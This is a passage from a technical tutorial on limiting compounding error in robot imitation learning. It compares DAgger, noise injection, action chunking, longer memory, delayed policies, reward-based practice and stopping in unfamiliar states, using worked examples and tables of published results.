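times what it would be without any data. Two centimetres from the axis, this is 98% if $\ell$ is 1 centimetre and 1% if $\ell$ is 20 centimetres. The standard way to choose $\ell$ is to maximise the probability of the recorded data. Since every recorded $y$ is zero, that probability is the same for all values of $\ell$. The demonstration that couldn't determine the recovery speed can't determine how uncertain the robot should be about it either.

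A low variance also doesn't rule out a shared error. Suppose 50 people steer left around a post with a sideways velocity of $-1$ and 50 steer right with $+1$. A model that treats the difference between left and right as random noise predicts a velocity of 0, with a standard error of about 0.1. With 10,000 people split the same way, the standard error falls to 0.01, but the prediction still leads into the post.

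## Changing the data or the execution instead of the policy's form

A demonstration along one line contains no examples of recovering from a sideways push. Engineers can ask the demonstrator what to do after such a push, or disturb the demonstrator on purpose. They can also change how many actions the robot carries out between observations, or let the robot practise. None of these remedies restricts the mathematical form of the policy.

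### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It trains a policy in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The learner runs its current policy, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
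3. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

The expert may also take control at random steps during the rollouts. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee compares these policies with the single policy that best fits the labels from all $N$ rounds, whose average error is $\epsilon_N$. Each round's data come from the current policy's own rollouts, so they measure its error in the states it reaches. Training on everything collected so far brings the average of these errors close to $\epsilon_N$ after enough rounds, and at least one policy is no worse than the average. For that policy,

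$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+\text{a constant},$$

where $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over.

The proof requires a strongly convex training loss, which the kart's linear controller has but a neural network does not. The proof also doesn't ensure that $\epsilon_N$ is small, because the class may contain no policy that can copy the expert in all the collected states.

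With continuous actions, counting exact mismatches is as useless here as it was for behaviour cloning, but the average size of the learner's action errors in its own states is informative if the system is stable under the expert. We can treat the learner's rollout as the expert's rollout with these errors added as disturbances, so the average gap between the two is at most $C/(1-\rho)$ times the average error. The gap can't grow exponentially while the errors stay small, even if the system is unstable without the expert.

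In the kart game, extra laps by the human driver had not reduced falls. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger got stuck at obstacles in early rounds but learned to get past them, covering an average distance of about 3,000 on stages roughly 4,250 long. DAgger raised accuracy only slightly, from 83.6% to 85.5%, in reading handwritten words letter by letter, where an earlier guess changes just a small part of the next input.

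Labelling the states a learned policy visits is harder for the expert than giving demonstrations. In the kart game, a person had to supply the right steering for images produced by driving that was not their own. In Mario, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and label any number of states. A person labelling a robot arm's states must choose the right command without feeling its effect, while a partly trained policy moves real objects.

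### Demonstrations that spread out

The expert need not answer questions if the original demonstrations already cover enough states for plain behaviour cloning to avoid exponential error growth. The theorem that Simchowitz and colleagues prove about this requires the expert's states at each step after the first to be *well spread*. This means that they have a probability density that changes gradually across some convex region, and that they rarely fall outside the region or close to its edge. The expert must keep the system stable, and both the expert and the learner must be deterministic and smooth. Once the on-expert error $E$, summed over the steps, is small enough, the extra cost is at most

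$$(8+16B^2+16\beta^2)\,\frac{H d^2C^2}{(1-\rho)^2}\,\bigl(E+\sqrt{\epsilon}\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is the number of state dimensions, $B$ bounds the size of the actions, $\beta$ bounds how sharply the policies curve, and $\epsilon$ is the probability that a state lies outside the region or near its edge.

The bound grows only linearly with the horizon $H$, but it is very loose. For 100 steps, two dimensions, $\rho=0.9$ and $B=\beta=C=1$, the factor in front of the last bracket is 1.6 million. The total cost over 100 steps can't exceed 100, so the bound gives no information unless $E+\sqrt\epsilon$ is below about 0.00006.

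The earlier one-dimensional example shows why spread helps. The harmful learner's action differed from the expert's by $0.6|x|$, which was tiny because $x$ hardly varied in the demonstrations. If $x$ typically varied by 0.1, the difference would be about 0.06, and a regression would reject the harmful policy.

A skilled expert makes this condition harder to meet, because the better the expert corrects errors, the less the later part of each recording shows about how to correct them. If the starting positions vary by 10 centimetres and the expert halves every deviation at each step, the positions vary by only 0.1 millimetres after ten steps.

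### Disturbing the expert

Noise injection restores the spread by disturbing the expert throughout the task. In the version Zhang and colleagues analyse, the expert chooses an action, the computer adds a small random disturbance before carrying it out, and the expert responds to the resulting state. The recorded action is the one the expert chose, without the disturbance. Some demonstrations, half of them in the theorem, are left undisturbed.

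In the unstable system $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$, an expert that plays $u=-1.5x$ without noise soon brings $x$ close to zero, and policies $u=kx$ with different values of $k$ then fit the recordings almost equally well. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each action keeps $x$ varying with a standard deviation of about 0.115, so the learner's typical error is $0.115\,|k+1.5|$. If this error is below 0.057, $k$ is within 0.5 of the expert's value, which is close enough to keep the system stable.

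Noise also lets the learner distinguish the two systems whose recordings were identical. It pushes $p$ away from zero, so the recordings show one expert reacting with $-1.4p$ and the other with $+0.9p$.

The theorem compares two sums of squared errors. $E_{\text{demo}}$ sums the learner's action errors over the mixed demonstrations, and $E_{\text{roll}}$ sums the gaps in state and action between the learner's and the expert's rollouts, with each step's contribution capped at 1. If the noise has size $\sigma$, then

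$$E_{\text{roll}}\le K\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{demo}},$$

where $K$ depends on the system but not on the horizon $T$. The system need not be stable on its own. The expert must keep it stable, and the dynamics, the expert and the learner must all be smooth.

Unlike the spread-data theorem, this one doesn't require the data to vary in every direction of the state space. The noise and the policy's errors both enter the system through the actions, so to a first approximation, the errors can't push the state in any direction that the noise can't. The noise also spreads the data most in the directions where errors grow most.

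The recordings should keep the intended actions, because recording the disturbed ones would teach the learner to reproduce the noise. Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. Noise of about 0.4 on a scale from $-1$ to 1 improved the learner when the recordings kept the intended actions, but ruined it when they kept the disturbed ones.

The undisturbed demonstrations are necessary because noise can shift the average path. For instance, if an action affects the state through its square, disturbances of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ don't cancel, because both add 0.01. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner trained only on disturbed runs can have an error that more data will not remove. Training on both kinds of data let them use larger noise, which improved performance up to a point.

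On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise worked about as well as DAgger, even though the expert supplied all the data in advance. On a simulated humanoid, noise injection was more reliable than DAgger, partly because DAgger's early policies produced poor rollouts to label.

The smoothness assumption excludes abrupt changes, such as when a gripper first touches an object. Zhang and colleagues also warn that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for very dexterous tasks. The theorem covers only states near the expert's path, so a robot trained with noise of a few millimetres may not learn to recover from a 5-centimetre push.

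### Carrying out several actions at once

Action chunking changes the execution and keeps the same demonstrations. The policy predicts several actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before it observes again. Observing less often can prevent errors from growing if the instability comes from the policy's own reactions.

In the stable system $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$, the harmful reaction $u=+0.2x$ makes $x$ grow by a factor of 1.1 per step. Suppose the learner instead predicts a whole chunk and expects $x$ to halve at every step, as it did in the demonstrations. Starting from $x$, it plans the actions $0.2x$, $0.1x$, $0.05x$ and so on. The first action still pushes $x$ the wrong way, but the system's own stability then has time to act:

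| Actions carried out before looking again | Size of $x$ afterwards, relative to its size before |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.64 |

With chunks of four or more, the error shrinks from one observation to the next, although the learner still reacts in the wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, then

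$$E_{\text{roll}}\le K\,E_{\text{demo}},$$

with no dependence on the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy. Predicting a long chunk is not enough, because a policy that carries out one action and then predicts again is still subject to the lower bound.

The theorem also assumes that each chunk the learner outputs is what some policy would do in an imagined system that the policy keeps stable. The imagined system may be wrong, as in the example, where $x$ doesn't really halve. But an ordinary network just outputs a list of actions, and standard training doesn't enforce this condition. Zhang and colleagues suggest enforcing it explicitly or relying on the tendency of particular networks to satisfy it.

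Chunking can be very harmful in an unstable system. Under $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$, an error in the first action of an eight-step chunk grows 128-fold before the policy next receives the state. Consistent with this, chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah.

Action chunking worked much better on Robomimic's Tool Hang task, where a low-level controller tracks the commanded hand motion. Zhang and colleagues trained learners on 100 rollouts of a deterministic policy that acted only on the current state. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, while the number of actions the network predicted made little difference. With 50 rollouts, noise injection also helped.

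These results fit the theorem, but they don't show that Tool Hang satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Goyal measured errors on twelve simulated manipulation tasks and found that they rarely faded while the robot replayed fixed actions.

### Memory or compounding error

People demonstrating a task to a robot pause, remember what they have tried, and stick to a plan, so their actions depend on more than what the robot's cameras currently show. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunking helps mainly because it lets a policy with a short memory imitate this behavior.

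Suppose a demonstrator pauses for ten steps before inserting a part. The images hardly change during the pause, so a policy that takes only the latest two as input can't determine how long the pause has lasted. If it matched the frequencies in the demonstrations, it would start moving with a probability of about one tenth at each step, and 12% of its pauses would last more than 20 steps. Executing a chunk of actions that covers the rest of the pause and the next movement avoids making this choice at every step.

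To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting a gear and operating kitchen fixtures. Each policy took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and the robot carried out between 1 and 15 of them. These comparisons used at least 200 demonstrations per task.

With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate chunk length. When the demonstrations came from programs that used only information also available to the policy, success was highest with one action at a time and fell almost steadily as chunks grew longer.

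Human and programmed demonstrations differ in more than memory, and for three of the four tasks the comparison can't separate memory from those other differences. For the fourth, the table leg, Zeng and colleagues added hidden plans, delays of up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements to the program, and an intermediate chunk length again became best.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding error directly in the table-leg task. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that imitated the memoryless program did best with four actions at a time. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, adding data changed the best number of actions only slightly.

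They then used a variant of DAgger in which a person marks where each failed run went wrong and the programmed expert takes over from there. After three rounds of 40 corrections, shorter chunks had a slight advantage for the memoryless expert, but there was no noticeable difference for the other. One person had to annotate 1,500 failures for the experiment.

Noise injection improved success at some settings but didn't consistently favour short chunks. Noise also makes chunks harder to predict, because the later actions in a recorded chunk respond to disturbances that were unpredictable when the chunk began.

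#### The conflict over Tool Hang

Zhang and colleagues' expert had no memory, yet chunking helped the policies trained to imitate it. Zeng and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The 100 training runs may have been too few, which would have made compounding error unusually large. Or, since the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, keeping just the successful runs may have made the data look as if they came from an expert with memory.

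The small amount of data is a plausible explanation, and Zeng and colleagues' result with 100 demonstrations supports it. The filtering explanation doesn't work when the expert is deterministic and the learner can see its full state, because discarding failed runs removes some states from the data but doesn't change the action recorded in any state that remains.

The chunking theorem assumes that errors fade by themselves. In all four of Zeng and colleagues' simulated tasks, however, the policy commands velocities or changes in position, so a hand that is 1 centimetre off tends to stay 1 centimetre off until the policy corrects it. Their results therefore limit how much the theorem explains in practice, but they don't contradict it.

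#### Giving the policy a longer memory

If missing memory is the problem, giving the policy more past images should reduce the need for chunks. On the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations, executing six actions at a time worked best when the policy received two frames, but executing one or two worked best when it received 16 or 20.

Zeng and colleagues then tested two real tasks with two-armed robots, using more than 500 demonstrations for each. One was to tip a single pill out of a bottle, and the other was to slide a paper slip into a bag barely larger than the slip. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

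| Frames the policy sees | Pill: 2 actions at a time | Pill: 4 | Pill: 8 | Slip: 2 actions at a time | Slip: 4 | Slip: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

In both tasks, the best number of actions fell from eight to two when the policy received eight frames instead of two. The evidence that longer memory raises the best success rate is weaker. For the paper slip, the best policies with eight and two frames differed by one success in 20. In simulation with 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-memory policy reached 93.2% and the best short-memory policy 90.6%, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 test runs each.

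A policy with more memory also needs more data, because it has to learn from a much larger range of inputs. Performance fell again at 12 frames in both real tasks. In one simulated version of the block-pushing task, longer memory lowered success substantially.

#### Old observations instead of chunks

Lazzati and colleagues separate the effects differently, using *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Such a policy can reproduce a pause if the image it uses is from before the pause began. The earlier observation also comes from a state in which less error has accumulated.

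The table gives success rates in percent, using the best chunk length or delay for each method. "Random delay" takes each action from a chunk-predicting network but picks the age of the observation at random at every step. "Averaged" combines the network's predictions from several past observations:

| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed | Random delay | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
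| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 42.2 |

On the 90 LIBERO tasks, a delayed policy did better than chunking, so the robot didn't need to commit to a sequence of actions. On the four Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay recovered only part of chunking's benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to *implicit ensembling*. A network that predicts chunks learns to predict each action from observations of different ages, and using a variety of these predictions makes the policy more robust, much as combining several separately trained models would.

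The good results with random delays support this explanation, but the Tool Hang results with averaged predictions are hard to reconcile with it. Averaging combines the predictions most directly and gave more accurate actions on held-out Robomimic data, yet it succeeded less often than a single delayed policy.

Lazzati and colleagues also found little relation, across the LIBERO tasks, between signs of memory in the demonstrations and the benefit of chunking. Chunking sometimes helped a lot even when the current image predicted the demonstrator's actions about as well as an older one, which suggests that compounding error also matters. They prove that chunks and delays of $k$ steps both reduce the worst-case growth in smooth deterministic systems from about $2^H$ to $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H=100$ and $k=10$, the reduced growth is still a factor of 26 billion, so the theorem gives a possible explanation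 for why chunking helps but doesn't guarantee good performance.

Differences in the amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. Each LIBERO task has 50 demonstrations, and Lazzati and colleagues say that policies with long memories usually do poorly with so few. Zeng and colleagues found such policies useful with several hundred demonstrations. Chunking is therefore most likely to be needed to limit compounding error when demonstrations are few, which is also when engineers are most likely to consider a stability constraint.

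Action chunks and delays both slow a robot's response to a push. At ten actions per second, a robot that carries out eight actions at a time may not react for 0.8 seconds. This is consistent with the lower recovery rates for longer chunks in LIBERO-Recover.

### Practice with a reward

Reinforcement learning can improve a cloned policy by letting the robot practise and favouring actions that lead to success. *From Prior to Pro* (Sun and Song, 2026) starts with a flow-matching policy trained on demonstrations and keeps it fixed. A small second network corrects the policy's action chunks, and a third, the *critic*, learns from recorded rewards to estimate how well each chunk will turn out.

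Training favours corrections that raise the critic's estimate and penalises large ones. It lifts the penalty only where the critic predicts an improvement and its estimate is consistent with the rewards the robot has received. This second condition prevents the policy from exploiting the critic's overestimates. During practice, the robot samples several possible chunks and executes the one the critic rates highest.

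Sun and Song deliberately started with few demonstrations, 20 for Can and 50 for Square, Transport and Tool Hang. They report that practice reliably improved the policies, whether the input was state measurements or camera images, and also worked on a real belt-assembly task.

They call the process *distribution contraction* because the policy concentrates on successful actions. This is different from contraction of the robot's motion. In the system $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$, suppose a policy outputs $u_t=0.2x_t$ plus random noise. Removing the noise concentrates the policy's actions, but $x$ still grows by a factor of 1.1 per step.

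Practice can make the motion more contracting if rewards also change how the policy reacts to $x$. A policy that drifts away will fail more often, so training should favour reactions that bring the robot back. But the policy can learn these reactions only from displacements that occur during practice. A robot that has practised correcting errors of a few millimetres may still have no useful response to a push of 20 centimetres.

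### Stopping in unfamiliar states

A robot can also act only in states that resemble the demonstrations, and otherwise stop or call for help. The lookup policy from He et al. compares the current image with every training image, so it could be used to detect unfamiliar states.

With a 1% risk of a mistake at each of 100 steps, the quadratic bound on the damage was 50.5 units. If the robot recognised its first mistake immediately and stopped, limiting the total damage to 5 units, the expected damage would be at most 5. But if the risks were independent, it would stop in 63% of runs. Selective imitation can therefore limit the harm from errors without completing the task more often.

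False alarms reduce completion further. An alarm that goes off wrongly in 0.1% of steps would interrupt a third of all 400-step runs. A less sensitive alarm would miss more real failures, and some failures look like familiar states anyway, such as a gripper that has closed just above a bowl. Stopping must also be safe, which it usually is for an arm above an empty table but not for a drone or a walking robot.

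### What each remedy needs and guarantees

The remedies differ from stability constraints in both their requirements and the kind of failure they prevent:

| Approach | What it needs | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Stability constraint | a known goal and a robot that follows the planned motion | the plan reaches the goal from every covered start, even if the demonstrations are poor |
| Contraction constraint | a policy form that makes rollouts converge, and accurate execution | rollouts approach one another, even if all of them miss the target |
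| DAgger | an expert who can label the learner's states, and a policy class that can fit the labels | a small average error in the learner's own rollouts |
| Well-spread demonstrations | variation in every direction, smooth policies and an expert who keeps the system stable | an error bound that grows linearly with the horizon |
| Noise injection | safe disturbances, smooth dynamics and an expert who keeps the system stable | a similar bound near the expert's path |
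| Action chunking | a system that is stable without feedback, and suitable chunks | an error bound that does not grow with the horizon |
| Longer memory | enough demonstrations to learn from long histories | no bound on error growth |
| Practice with a reward | many trials and a way to recognise success | no bound for states outside the practice runs |
| Stopping | a reliable alarm and a safe way to stop | less damage, but not a completed task |

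A stability constraint covers distant starting points that no expert has visited, but it can't determine how the expert would act there. DAgger and noise injection record how the expert acts in a limited set of states, and engineers can combine these data with a stability constraint. In the example with the fast and slow fields, noise could push the hand 1 centimetre off the demonstrated line. An expert following the fast field would then return at 1 centimetre per second, and one following the slow field at 0.1 millimetres per second. A stable policy could learn the demonstrator's recovery speed from those recordings instead of taking it from the model's settings.
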